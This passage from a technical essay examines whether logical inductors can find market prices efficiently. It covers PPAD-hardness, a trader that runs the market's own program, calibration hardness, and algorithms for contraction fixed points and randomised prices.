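On day 24 the right-hand side is about 0.244, just under the hardness threshold of 1/4, and it halves every day after that. The trader also stays within its budget, because its orders at acceptable prices are small. If it first trades on day 27, its losses always total less than 50 cents. The weights and budgets therefore delay the hard problem by only a few weeks.

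MarketMaker would not benefit from considering only the worlds that Budgeter counts as possible. The trader can choose sentences about distant digits of π that no published theorem mentions. Every combination of their truth values is possible until the deductive process reaches them.

Other traders are a more serious complication. Suppose the hard trader has weight c, and another trader orders C·(1/2 − p_i) shares of each of the same sentences, so that it buys below 50 cents and sells above. Their orders cancel when

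p_i = (C/2 + c·F_i(p))/(C + c).

If F has Lipschitz constant L, the right-hand side has Lipschitz constant cL/(C + c). When C is larger than cL, this constant is below 1, and repeated correction converges quickly to the stable prices. One heavy enough trader can therefore make the combined problem easy while its budget lasts.

The hard trader still works when the other traders' orders are small. Let h_1, …, h_d be their orders for these sentences, and let H be the square root of h_1² + … + h_d². If H is less than half the hard trader's effective weight (after Budgeter's scaling), then on a late enough day the residual is still below 1/2 and the prices still solve the circuit. But the construction doesn't guarantee that H is this small. The list contains every polynomial-time trader, including many that trade the same sentences. All the traders after the tenth have a combined weight equal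 to that of the tenth, so the weights alone do not make their orders negligible. Whether the prices still solve the circuit depends on the order of the list, which the published algorithm doesn't specify.

PPAD-hardness also does not show that any single trader produces a hard sequence of circuits. It concerns methods that must find an approximate fixed point for every circuit, whereas a trader is a fixed program that outputs one circuit each day. For each such program, there might be a fast method that works on its circuits but fails on others.

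If the trader goes through all circuits in order, the circuit it reaches on day n has a description of only about log₂ n bits, because there are about 2^s descriptions of s bits. On day one million, that is about 20 bits. Such a circuit has fewer than log₂ n nodes, so there are at most about n^1.6 ways to assign one of the three values to each node. Exhaustive search is therefore fast enough for every circuit in the sequence.

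Cryptography gives a better sequence, because it can supply random instances that stay hard even for someone who sees the random bits. But a trader is deterministic, so it would have to take these bits from something like the digits of π or a hash function, and we would also have to assume that no fast algorithm can exploit the pattern in them. Under that assumption, and if no other trader trades on its sentences, a single trader would make the price-finding step hard day after day.

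The example of the trader that squares numbers needs no such assumption, because that trader is a single program whose prices become exponentially long. Other traders can disturb it only with orders about as large as its budget allows. Smaller orders move the stable price only slightly, and the market still needs almost as many digits.

### Prices of goods

The same obstacle arises in markets for ordinary goods. In 2010, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that any process that adjusts prices using only past prices and the excess demand at those prices can take a number of steps exponential in the number of goods. Such a process is limited in the same way as a price-finder that can only evaluate its traders' demand.

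When the demand formulas are known, markets for goods are harder to analyse than markets for sentences. A trader in a logical inductor may submit any continuous formula as its demand, so a circuit translates directly into prices. A buyer's demand for goods must come from preferences and a limited income, which in some markets rules out the demands a circuit would need. Constant-accuracy results came first for non-monotone markets, where raising a good's price can increase demand for it. Deligkas and colleagues credit Rubinstein with proving that approximate equilibria in these markets are PPAD-hard to find at some constant error.

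Fisher markets are a closer comparison. For them, PPAD-hardness at a constant level of error is equivalent to the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and the permitted error grows with the size of the market. MarketMaker has a single tolerance that covers all sentences together, so a large error on one sentence uses up the allowance for the others. This is why MarketMaker's problem can be proved PPAD-hard at a constant tolerance without assuming the conjecture.

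## Can a reasoner meet the same guarantee without solving fixed-point problems?

MarketMaker's task is PPAD-hard because the algorithm must find safe prices against any trader it receives. The definition of a logical inductor is looser, requiring only that no polynomial-time trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk over an infinite run. It does not mention fixed points. A different algorithm could post prices that lose money to some trader on some days, as long as such losses eventually stop.

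The hardness of one step therefore does not show that the guarantee takes a lot of computation to meet. Showing that requires an argument that covers every algorithm with the guarantee, including undiscovered ones. One such argument is short and does not involve PPAD.

### A trader that runs the market's program

Suppose a program computes a market's prices for day n in time polynomial in n. Let χ_n be the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. On day n, a trader runs the market's program to find the price of χ_n. The trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. Any price for χ_n is wrong by at least 50 cents, so the trader gains at least that much.

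This trader satisfies the continuity requirement. It works out the day's price before submitting its rule, so the rule is just "buy one share" or "sell one share" at any price, and a constant order is a continuous function of prices. An earlier trader made the same bets but violated the requirement, because its rule jumped from buying to selling at 50 cents.

Pricing χ_n very close to 50 cents does not protect the market. At a price of 49.9999 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains 50.0001 cents. A price near the threshold is safe only if traders can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

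The trader also has to limit its risk, so it keeps only one bet open at a time. Until the deductive process settles χ_n, there are worlds consistent with the published theorems in which the trader has lost as much as 50 cents on its bet. If it bet every day while the deductive process fell further and further behind, these possible losses would grow without limit, and the trader would not count as exploiting the market.

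To know when it can bet again, the trader can use a test from another of Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs. On day n, for each earlier day m, the trader spends n steps checking whether the theorems published by day m settle the sentence. This takes about n² steps in total. The test may detect a settled bet late, but it never marks an open bet as settled.

The argument assumes that the theory behind the market can describe computer programs, so that it can prove which price the market's program outputs. It also assumes that the deductive process eventually publishes enough theorems to settle each χ_n. Settlement can take any length of time because the trader can wait. The trader's possible losses never exceed 50 cents, and it wins at least 50 cents infinitely often.

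So no polynomial-time market over such a theory is a logical inductor. This would hold if PPAD problems were easy, and even if P equalled NP. The argument does not apply to the published algorithm, which keeps adding traders with higher-degree polynomial time limits. Its running time therefore outgrows every polynomial, so no polynomial-time trader can run it.

The argument does not show that a logical inductor needs exponential time. If every other part of the work were easy, a market could wait to admit traders with time limit n^k until log₂ log₂ n exceeded k, and might then run in roughly n^(log₂ log₂ n) time. The exponent is only about 4.3 on day one million and 8.4 on day 10^100. Any longer running time has to come from other parts of the work, such as the search for prices.

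### Traders with a fixed time limit

PPAD matters more directly if the market has more time than its traders. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that their framework would also work with a stricter limit on traders, such as time proportional to n². This would yield "dumber" inductors that run faster. The previous argument then doesn't apply to a market that takes n^10 steps, because no trader has time to run the market's program.

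Whether such a market can run in polynomial time depends on more than finding prices. Some of the other costs are easy to reduce:

- The market has to list traders whose time limits are C·n² for every constant C. It can admit each one only when n is at least C and at least the trader's position on the list. Running them all then takes at most about n^4 steps a day. A late start does not protect the market from losing to a trader forever, because the trades it misses are worth only a fixed amount.
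- In the paper's standard example, the deductive process publishes on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The number of such theorems grows exponentially. The process could instead run a theorem prover for n steps and publish what it has found.
- TradingFirm keeps a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. Budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 dollars and so on would be enough, since any trader with limited losses fits within one of them. If trader k's copy with budget b has weight 2^(−k)/b², all the copies together can still lose at most $2.

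Traders must also be unable to write enormous numbers by repeated squaring, which a limit on chains of multiplications would ensure.

Budgeter is harder to fix, because deciding which worlds the published theorems allow is NP-hard. A faster version could treat a bet as settled only when the sentence itself, or its negation, appears among the theorems. But this would weaken the guarantee. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The trader pays $5 for shares worth at least $10 in every possible world. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as a profit of at least $5. The faster version would never count it, because neither bet would ever settle, so a market could offer these prices forever.

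A fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD would therefore not be enough to make the published construction fast, even with this limit on traders. A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would be enough, because it could find both the worst possible world for a trader and the prices. So any proof that this version of the guarantee cannot be met in polynomial time would also prove that P and NP differ. The previous argument did not need to assume that they differ, because its traders could always run for longer than the market.

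### What calibrated forecasters have to compute

A theorem that covers every algorithm already exists for a different guarantee, calibration, which requires a forecaster's probabilities to match observed frequencies (Hazan and Kakade, 2012, *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*). A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast.

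How we group the days matters a great deal. Suppose we round each forecast to the nearest of 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, and an adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Then it rains after every forecast that rounds to 45% and stays dry after every forecast that rounds to 55%. A forecaster who doesn't randomize will have an average error of at least 50 percentage points, whatever she predicts.

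*Weak calibration* avoids this by dividing each day between neighbouring groups. A forecast of 48% counts 70% towards the 45% group and 30% towards the 55% group, so a small change in the forecast only slightly changes how the day counts. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, point out that a forecaster can beat this adversary under a similar rule by alternating between 49.99% and 50.01%, which makes it rain every other day. With the groups above, the errors on rainy and dry days almost cancel within each group, leaving an average error of about a tenth of a percentage point.

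For d possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of d probabilities that sum to 1. Hazan and Kakade divide the set of all such lists into small simplices. Each forecast p_t is a weighted average of the corners of the simplex that contains it, and the weights w_v(p_t) determine how much day t counts towards each corner v. Let X_t be the list with a 1 for the outcome that occurs on day t and 0 for the others. The weak calibration rate after T days is

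(1/T)·Σ_v ‖Σ_t w_v(p_t)·(p_t − X_t)‖,

where the bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The rate is never more than 2. The precision is ε if the corners of each simplex are less than ε apart, measured in the same way.

Suppose that, for some constant c > 0 and every precision ε, an algorithm achieves a rate of at most ε^c against any sequence of outcomes, and its total running time over all T days is polynomial in d and 1/ε. Hazan and Kakade prove that every problem in PPAD would then have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm.

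### From forecasts to equilibria

The proof uses the forecaster to find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player has d strategies, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The outcome to be forecast is the pair of strategies that the players choose, so there are d² outcomes. Each round has three steps:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair of strategies.
2. For each player, we take the forecast of the opponent's strategy and compute a response to it. We then draw the player's strategy at random from that response.
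3. We tell the forecaster which pair of strategies came up.

An exact best response can jump when the forecast changes slightly, as the rain does at 50%. The proof therefore uses the average of the best responses to all points within δ of the forecast in each coordinate. This averaged response is at most 2dδ worse for a player than the best response, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/δ² if 2 < d < 1/δ.

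Matching pennies shows why this procedure leads to an equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if they match. If the forecast gives each player a 60% chance of heads, the first player always responds with heads and the second always responds with tails, which doesn't fit the forecast. Only forecasts near 50% for both players produce outcomes that fit them.

Let B(v) be the distribution of outcomes when players respond to forecast v. In the rounds where the forecast is near v, the average outcome is close to B(v). Calibration requires this average to be close to v as well, so v must be an approximate fixed point of B.

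After the last round, the algorithm chooses a round at random, and then a random corner v of the simplex containing that round's forecast, using the weights w_v as probabilities. The expected distance between v and B(v) is at most the expected calibration rate plus

ε + 4ε/δ².

If the distance is γ, neither player can gain more than 2γ + 2dδ by deviating from the strategies in B(v). A small δ makes the responses more accurate but also steeper. Hazan and Kakade balance the two effects by setting δ to ε^(1/3). With probability above 1/2, the algorithm then returns strategies from which neither player can gain more than

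4F + 22·d·ε^(1/3),

where F is a bound on the forecaster's calibration rate for d² outcomes. This holds for d > 2 and ε < 1/d³.

For a game with ten strategies per player and a target of 0.1, each of the two terms could be 0.05. The calibration rate would then have to be at most 0.0125 and ε about 10^(−11). An ε this small makes the method impractical, but the running time is still polynomial in d and 1/ε. Since finding equilibria to polynomially small error is PPAD-hard, the theorem follows.

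The proof uses only the forecaster's forecasts, so it holds no matter how the forecaster works internally. But its hardness result applies to the total time over all rounds, not the time for each forecast. If weak calibration required exponentially many rounds, the total time would be exponential even if every forecast were easy to compute. Hazan and Kakade listed the number of rounds required as an open question.

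Foster and Hart describe the same effect without games. They call forecasts "leaky" if other people can act on them before the outcome occurs. Forecasts computed without randomness are always leaky, because anyone can run the same computation. If the outcome is always g(c) when the forecast is c, for some continuous function g, then most of a smoothly calibrated forecaster's forecasts must eventually be close to fixed points of g. They conclude that smoothly calibrated forecasters must in general be more complex than ordinary calibrated ones, which can use randomness and keep each forecast secret until the outcome is decided.

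### Limits without rates

A logical inductor also makes forecasts that others can act on, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is calibrated in a similar sense. Their tests also vary continuously with the price. But their theorems apply only in the limit, whereas Hazan and Kakade's proof requires a specific bound on the error after a specific number of rounds.

The calibration theorem for logical inductors can also allow large errors to recur forever. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain distant digit of π is even, and false otherwise. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But at the end of each cluster, at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the average price is off by at least 40 cents.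 The theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If traders can learn the truth values of earlier sentences before the market prices the next one, the average error does converge to zero, but there is still no bound on how long this takes.

A logical inductor can post any prices for the first 2^1000 days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. If a trader exploits the changed market, a second trader can store the changed prices in its program and trade in the original market as if it had seen them. Its profits differ from the first trader's by at most a fixed amount, so it exploits the original market, which therefore was not a logical inductor.

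This blocks a direct use of Hazan and Kakade's method. We could turn a game into a series of sentences and read an equilibrium from their prices, but no polynomial number of days would guarantee that the market had started to price them well.

A version of logical induction with rates would have to limit how much each trader can gain by a given day. It could not guarantee a computable date by which each theorem's price approaches $1, because the halting problem rules that out for every logical inductor. The published algorithm already limits gains, to about 3·2^(k+b) dollars for trader k with budget b, but this limit can be enormous. There are about 2^s programs of s bits, so a trader whose program contains a 100-bit description of a game could be number 2^100 on the list of traders. Even if the weights shrank like 1/k² instead of 2^(−k), that trader's limit would be around 2^200 dollars.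 At a few cents a day, it would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach that limit.

Hazan and Kakade's method would require the limit to grow at most polynomially with the length of the trader's program and more slowly than the number of days. This may be achievable, because standard methods for combining the advice of N experts have losses that grow only as a power of log N. The bets would also have to settle within a known, polynomial delay. Otherwise, a trader might have to wait exponentially long between bets, and the limit would do little to constrain the prices on any particular day.

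### Sentences that depend on prices

Two constructions may force a logical inductor to find fixed points even without rates. Both are sketches, not published theorems. They use sentences whose truth depends on the day's prices, so that a trader's profits are real however the market set those prices.

Let F be a continuous map of the cube into itself, and let p be the list of today's prices for d new sentences. Sentence i is true exactly when

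u_i < F_i(p),

where u_1, …, u_d are independent, unpredictable numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. At prices p, sentence i is then true with probability F_i(p). The trader that showed earlier that MarketMaker's task is hard orders F_i(p) − p_i shares of it. Its average gain is

(F_1(p) − p_1)² + … + (F_d(p) − p_d)².

For example, if the price is 30 cents and F_i(p) is 0.5, the trader buys 0.2 shares, which cost 6 cents and are worth 10 cents on average, so it gains an average of 4 cents, or 0.2² dollars. If the market's prices stay away from the fixed points of F, these gains add up. Bad luck is unlikely to cancel them, because the variance of the gain on each sentence is at most a quarter of the average gain. When the expected total gain reaches $100, its standard deviation is at most about $5.

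The numbers u_i must be unpredictable to the market itself, not only to traders. Take a single sentence with F(p) = 1 − p, whose only fixed point is 0.5, and suppose the market can compute in advance that u = 0.3. It can post a price of 69 cents. The sentence is then true, because 0.3 is less than F(0.69) = 0.31. The trader, which values the sentence at 31 cents, sells 0.38 shares and loses about 12 cents. The market has avoided a loss with a price far from the fixed point.

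This is a strong requirement when the market has more time than the traders. If the market runs for n^10 steps on day n, u_i could be a number that takes n^20 steps to compute. A trader limited to n² steps could compute that number only from day n^10 onwards. If it relied on its own computation to settle each bet and kept one bet open at a time, it might bet on day 2, then day 1,024, then day 2^100. Bets this sparse are enough for a guarantee about limits but useless for one with rates. Alternatively, the numbers could be truly random. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor can be given a new random bit each day, although they don't develop the idea.

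For some fixed-point problems, the trader can do without random numbers. One of them is Pure-Circuit, the PPAD-hard problem with NOR and PURIFY gates. Its gates leave enough freedom that the trader never needs to bet on a sentence at the input price where that sentence changes from true to false. Let each node of the circuit have its own sentence, and read prices of at most 30 cents as 0, prices of at least 70 cents as 1, and prices in between as garbage. The sentences and the trader's orders are as follows:

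| Sentence | True when | Buys a full share when | Sells a full share when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of NOR | the larger input price is below 0.5 | it is at most 0.3 | it is at least 0.7 |
| First output of PURIFY | the input price is above 0.4 | it is at least 0.5 | it is at most 0.3 |
| Second output of PURIFY | the input price is above 0.6 | it is at least 0.7 | it is at most 0.5 |

Between these values, the trader's order changes steadily and passes through zero exactly where the sentence changes from true to false, so the trader buys only true sentences and sells only false ones.

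Two adjustments limit the trader's risk. It reduces its order for a sentence as the price approaches the correct value of $0 or $1, and stops trading once the price is within 20 cents of that value. If its orders add up to more than one share, it scales them down to a total of one. With both adjustments, it never risks more than 80 cents on a single day's bets. If the prices violate any gate, at least one output is more than 30 cents from its correct value, so the trader's orders total one share and it gains at least 20 cents.

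As in the first argument of this section, the trader places new bets only after the old ones have settled. It would exploit the market if the prices violated some gate on infinitely many of its betting days, so a logical inductor's prices must solve the circuit on all but finitely many of those days. Other traders can't interfere with this, because the guarantee applies to each trader separately. If someone else's orders push the prices away from a solution, the circuit trader still makes its 20 cents. This differs from the earlier case, where a heavy trader with simple demands could make TradingFirm's combined demand easy to price.

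The absence of rates still changes the assumption we need. PPAD-hardness means that no fast algorithm solves every circuit, unless all of PPAD is easy. Here we need one program that issues a new circuit each day, such that every polynomial-time algorithm solves only finitely many of them. It would not be enough for every algorithm to fail infinitely often, since the failures might all come on days when the trader is waiting for a bet to settle. Cryptographic instances are the natural candidates, though, as noted earlier, a deterministic trader must get its random-looking bits from something like a hash function.

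If a program that runs in n² steps can issue such circuits, no polynomial-time market resists all traders that run in n² steps, whatever algorithm the market uses. The construction would also strengthen the result for ordinary logical inductors, which already need more than polynomial time. If the circuits took exponential time to solve, a market running in n^(log₂ log₂ n) time could not price them well enough, and any logical inductor would need exponential time on infinitely many days.

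## Which restrictions make the prices cheap to find?

The trader that made pricing PPAD-hard places orders on many sentences, and the price of each sentence affects the trader's orders for others, forming a loop. A market that refuses such orders can find its prices quickly, but every known way of refusing them also shuts out some useful traders. Alternatively, the market can accept every trader and draw its prices at random, or an auction can replace the market.

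### One sentence at a time

Suppose only one sentence is on sale, and the demand for it has Lipschitz constant L. Unless $0 or $1 is already safe, the halving search closes in on a price at which the trader does nothing. Within 2^(−n)/L of that price, the trader orders at most 2^(−n) shares, and it can gain at most $1 on each. The search therefore needs about

n + log₂ L

evaluations to meet the tolerance of day n. For n = 20 and L = 1,000, that is 30.

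The same method works for many sentences if the market can put them in a fixed order where the demand for each depends only on its own price and the prices before it. The market finds a price for the first sentence, substitutes it into the demand for the second, and continues down the list. Errors do not build up, because the demand for each later sentence depends on the earlier prices as posted, even if they are inexact. With 100 sentences, the market can allot each sentence a hundredth of the tolerance, which adds about seven halvings to each search and brings the total to about 3,700 evaluations.

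The fixed order excludes cyclic dependence, where the demand for φ depends on the price of ψ and the demand for ψ depends on the price of φ. Without cycles, a trader can still build a circuit out of sentences, but the market can compute its gates one after another.

In exchange, the reasoner loses some protection against inconsistent prices. Suppose each day brings a new sentence φ and its double negation, "not not φ". The market prices φ at 50 cents, then "not not φ" at either 20 or 80 cents, equally often. The later prices are accurate, so 80% of the sentences priced at 80 cents are true, as are 20% of those priced at 20 cents. A trader that could respond to both prices would buy the cheaper sentence, sell the more expensive one, and make 30 cents a day without risk. In the sequential market, the trader must order φ before seeing the second price. If it can't predict that price, it gains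 nothing on average from trading φ at 50 cents or "not not φ" at an accurate price, so the gap can recur every day.

A compromise is to allow cycles within small groups of sentences but not between groups. The number of evaluations then grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group, provided the tolerance shrinks slowly. Suppose there are 100 sentences in 50 pairs, with orders of at most one share and a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the tolerance on day n is 1/(n(n + 1)), Chen and Deng's upper bound on day 30 is about 370 million evaluations for all the pairs together, which takes less than a second at a billion evaluations a second. If the tolerance is 2^(−n), the bound is about 4 × 10^14 evaluations, which takes about five days at the same speed.

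### Demand that falls as prices rise

A single buyer usually wants less of something when it becomes more expensive. For many sentences, the corresponding condition is that

(g(p) − g(q))·(p − q) ≤ 0

for all price lists p and q, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Mathematicians call the pricing problem for such demand a monotone variational inequality, and they can solve it in polynomial time.

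The reason is that every evaluation rules out a large part of the cube, as it does in the halving search. Let p* be a list of prices at which the trader can gain nothing. Then g(p*)·(q − p*) ≤ 0 for every q in the cube. Adding the condition above, with p* in place of p, gives

g(q)·(p* − q) ≥ 0.

So if the market evaluates the demand at q and draws a plane through q at right angles to g(q), the safe prices lie on the side towards which the demand points. If q is the centre of gravity of the remaining region, the cut leaves at most about 63% of its volume. In ten dimensions, about 300 cuts shrink the region to the volume of a cube with sides of one millionth, whereas a grid with that spacing has 10^60 cells. A complete algorithm needs further steps because the remaining region may be long and thin, so its centre may not be a safe price.

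The argument uses only the last inequality, which can hold even when demand is not monotone. The Minty condition requires that some point p* satisfy this inequality for every q. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) shows that this weaker condition is enough to find a solution in polynomial time.

Many useful traders have monotone demand, such as those that buy a fixed bundle of shares and order fewer bundles as the bundle's price rises. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" does this. So does one that buys a share of "φ and ψ" and sells a share each of φ and ψ whenever the prices of φ and ψ total more than $1 plus the price of "φ and ψ". Even the two-sentence trader that drove repeated corrections away from the fixed point meets the condition, with equality.

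Traders that treat one price as evidence about another can violate the condition. Suppose a trader regards the price of u as the right price for w, so it orders p_u − p_w shares of w and does not trade u. If u rises by 20 cents and w by 10 cents, its order for w rises by 0.1 shares even though w has become more expensive. The product in the condition is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is positive, so the condition fails. If the trader also orders 1/2 − p_u shares of u, that order contributes −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, which brings the total to −0.03, and the condition holds. An order can therefore depend on other prices as long as each order responds strongly enough to its own price.

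Calibration is a more serious loss. Suppose a market prices half of all sentences at 20 cents, of which 5% are true, and the other half at 45 cents, of which 60% are true. A trader could profit by buying at 45 cents and selling at 20, but this means buying more at a higher price. A trader with monotone demand that orders a shares at 20 cents can order at most a shares at 45 cents. If it orders b, its average gain is

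(1/2)·(−0.15a + 0.15b),

which is never positive. If it has no other way to tell the two groups apart, it cannot exploit these badly calibrated prices.

The restriction also conflicts with the published algorithm. The sum of monotone demands is monotone, so TradingFirm could safely combine such traders. But Budgeter scales down all of a trader's orders by a common factor that depends on the prices, which can destroy monotonicity. The algorithm could instead use a constant factor, set in advance and small enough that the trader could afford its losses at any prices. This would also reduce orders that the trader could have afforded at the posted prices.

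### Bettors with fixed beliefs

For one class of traders, the market can calculate the price directly. Suppose each trader decides on a probability b for a sentence before the price appears, and bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. A trader with wealth W then orders

W(b − p)/(p(1 − p))

shares at price p, and sells if this number is negative. With $100 and a belief of 60%, it buys 40 shares at 50 cents. The denominator is the same for every trader, so the orders cancel when the sum of W(b − p) over all traders is zero. The price is therefore the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $300 and a belief of 20%, and another has $100 and a belief of 60%, the price is 30 cents. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock studied such markets in 2012.

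These markets also learn at a known rate. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by b/p when a sentence turns out to be true and by (1 − b)/(1 − p) when it turns out to be false, just as Bayes' rule would change the weight of a hypothesis that gave the sentence probability b. The total wealth stays constant, so no trader's share can exceed 1. If a trader starts with a share s, the market's total logarithmic loss therefore never exceeds that trader's by more than ln(1/s), and logical induction has no comparable bound. With 1,000 equally rich traders, the difference is at most 6.9, however many sentences the market prices.

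The market is vulnerable because the traders' beliefs must not depend on the price. Suppose two traders always believe 40% and 60%, and each day they bet on a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If they start with equal wealth, the price is 50 cents and the sentence is false. The 60% trader then has 40% of the wealth, so the next price is 48 cents and the sentence is true, which makes the two equally rich again. The price alternates between 50 and 48 cents forever. Anyone who noticed the pattern could make about 50 cents per share every day by selling on the 50-cent days and buying on the 48-cent days.

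A third trader could try to use this pattern by believing 90% when the price is below 50 cents and 10% otherwise. The average belief then depends on the price, so finding the price p means solving an equation with p on both sides, which is again a fixed-point problem.

### Targets that move less than prices

Suppose a trader orders F_i(p) − p_i shares of each sentence i, so that F gives its target prices. If F is a contraction, with Lipschitz constant 1 − γ for some γ > 0, then repeatedly replacing p with F(p) reaches accuracy ε in about (1/γ)·ln(1/ε) rounds. For ε = 2^(−20), that is about 1,400 rounds when γ = 0.01, but 14 billion when γ is one billionth.

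Later algorithms remove the dependence on γ. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) gave the first that needs only polynomially many evaluations when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference. The number of evaluations was proportional to d²·log(1/ε) for d sentences, and later work reduced it to d·log(1/ε). *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) explains how the search works and reduces its running time.

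The algorithm keeps a set of points that could still be the fixed point x*. Suppose it evaluates F at x, and F does not lower the ith coordinate. Then x* cannot be a point that differs from x most in the ith coordinate and lies below x there. If it were, and the difference were r, we would have

F_i(x) ≤ x*_i + (1 − γ)r < x*_i + r = x_i,

so F would lower that coordinate after all. For each coordinate, the points that differ from x most in that coordinate form two pyramids with their tips at x, one above and one below. Each evaluation eliminates one pyramid of every such pair. If x is a "balanced point", at which the two pyramids of each pair contain equal volumes of remaining candidates, the evaluation eliminates at least half of them.

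This method also works for maps with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because shrinking such a map slightly makes it a contraction. For 100 sentences and an accuracy of 2^(−20), the method needs at most about 4,400 evaluations.

Finding a balanced point is the slow step. The proof that one exists uses Brouwer's theorem, so the algorithm has to solve another fixed-point problem before each evaluation. The original version used brute force, which could take (1/ε)^d time. Chen and colleagues noticed that the map in this second problem also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so an older algorithm by Shellman and Sikorski can find its fixed points. This reduces the total time to (d·log(1/ε))^O(d).

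They also show how to split the sentences into two groups. An outer search proposes prices for one group, and an inner search then finds matching prices for the other. The outer search requires answers that could all come from a single map with Lipschitz constant 1, and inner solutions chosen independently may not meet this condition. The algorithm therefore requires that when two outer proposals are close together, their inner solutions are at least as close.

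Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) used this result to reduce the time to (d·log(1/ε))^O(√d). The square root comes from dividing the d sentences into √d groups of √d each. Solving one group takes time exponential in roughly √d and a polynomial number of evaluations. The searches are nested, so the evaluation counts for the √d groups multiply.

Even so, for 100 sentences and ε = 2^(−20), this expression is about 2,000^10 ≈ 10^33 if the hidden constant is 1. Repeated correction is much faster unless γ is tiny. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every γ. Finding one would also settle the long-standing question of whether several games used in program verification can be solved in polynomial time.

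The restriction on traders is severe, because their targets may not move further than the largest change in any price. A target can be an average of other prices, or 1 minus another price. But a trader might want to keep the price of "φ and ψ" at or above p_φ + p_ψ − 1, the lowest value consistent with the prices of φ and ψ. The restriction rules out this target, because it rises by two cents when both prices rise by one. A trader with monotone demand could enforce the same relation by trading the bundle described above.

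A market could also force a contraction by adding a heavy trader like the one described earlier. If the real trader's targets have Lipschitz constant 10, it is enough to add an artificial trader that orders 10·(1/2 − p_i) shares of each sentence. But the real trader then gains whatever the artificial one loses. Suppose a sentence is false and the real trader's target for it is 0. The combined demand is zero at a price of 5/11, or about 45 cents, where the real trader sells 0.45 shares and makes about 21 cents. If a new false sentence of this kind appeared every day, the real trader would make this profit forever, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

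### Random prices

Forecasters can avoid fixed-point problems by randomising. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, derive both deterministic and randomised calibrated forecasts from the principle that each forecast's error should tend to offset past errors. Announcing a single definite number requires a fixed point, but a forecaster that may draw its number at random can use von Neumann's minimax theorem instead and find the probabilities by linear programming.

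For rain, the random method is very simple. Suppose that over all the days with a forecast of 40%, it has rained on three more days than expected, and over the days with a forecast of 50%, on one day fewer. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. These probabilities are inversely proportional to the past errors, 3 and −1, so the weighted errors cancel:

(1/4)·3 + (3/4)·(−1) = 0.

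The expected effect on the record is then the same whether it rains or not. Either some forecast has no error or two neighbouring forecasts have errors in opposite directions, because it cannot rain less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. If the allowed forecasts are spaced 1/N apart, a slight variant of this method keeps the long-run average error to at most 1/(2N).

A market can use the minimax theorem in a similar way. If the probability of each world were known in advance, the market could price every sentence at its probability, and no trader would gain on average. The minimax theorem implies that, even without this knowledge, the market can draw prices at random from a single distribution that keeps the trader's average gain close to zero whichever world is true. This works even if the trader's demand is discontinuous. But the linear program in Foster and Hart's proof has a variable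 for every point of a grid, and the number of grid points is exponential in the number of sentences.

In *Expected Variational Inequalities*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) avoid the grid. They relax the variational inequality from the discussion of MarketMaker so that the solution is a probability distribution and the inequality has to hold only on average. In a market, the trader's average gain over the random prices must be at most ε in every world. They give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and log(B/ε), where B bounds the length of the demand vector. It uses the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice, so they also give a simpler algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε.

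If we only need protection in worlds that do not depend on the prices, correcting the prices repeatedly in small steps is enough. The market records the prices it passes through and draws one of them at random. By a standard bound, the trader's average gain after T steps is at most √d·B/√T. With 100 sentences and orders of at most one share each, 10^8 steps reduce this bound to one cent. For example, the two-sentence trader sends the prices around the edge of the square in a cycle of eight price pairs. If the market draws one of those pairs at random, the trader's average gain is exactly zero in every world.

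Small average gains also limit what TradingFirm can win over time. Its losses never exceed $2, and its expected gains add up to at most $1 if the tolerance on day n is 2^(−n). The probability that its total gain ever reaches X dollars is then at most 3/(X + 2), so it has at most a 1% chance of ever gaining $298. This bound holds only if the truth of the sentences does not depend on the prices drawn.

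To see what goes wrong otherwise, take the earlier trader that switches abruptly at 50 cents from buying one share to selling one. Suppose the market posts 49 or 50 cents with equal probability:

| Sentence | Gain at 49 cents | Gain at 50 cents | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True at either price | 51 cents | −50 cents | 0.5 cents |
| False at either price | −49 cents | 50 cents | 0.5 cents |
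| True exactly when its price is below 50 cents | 51 cents | 50 cents | 50.5 cents |

Moving the two prices closer together makes the first two averages as small as we like, but the last one stays above 50 cents.

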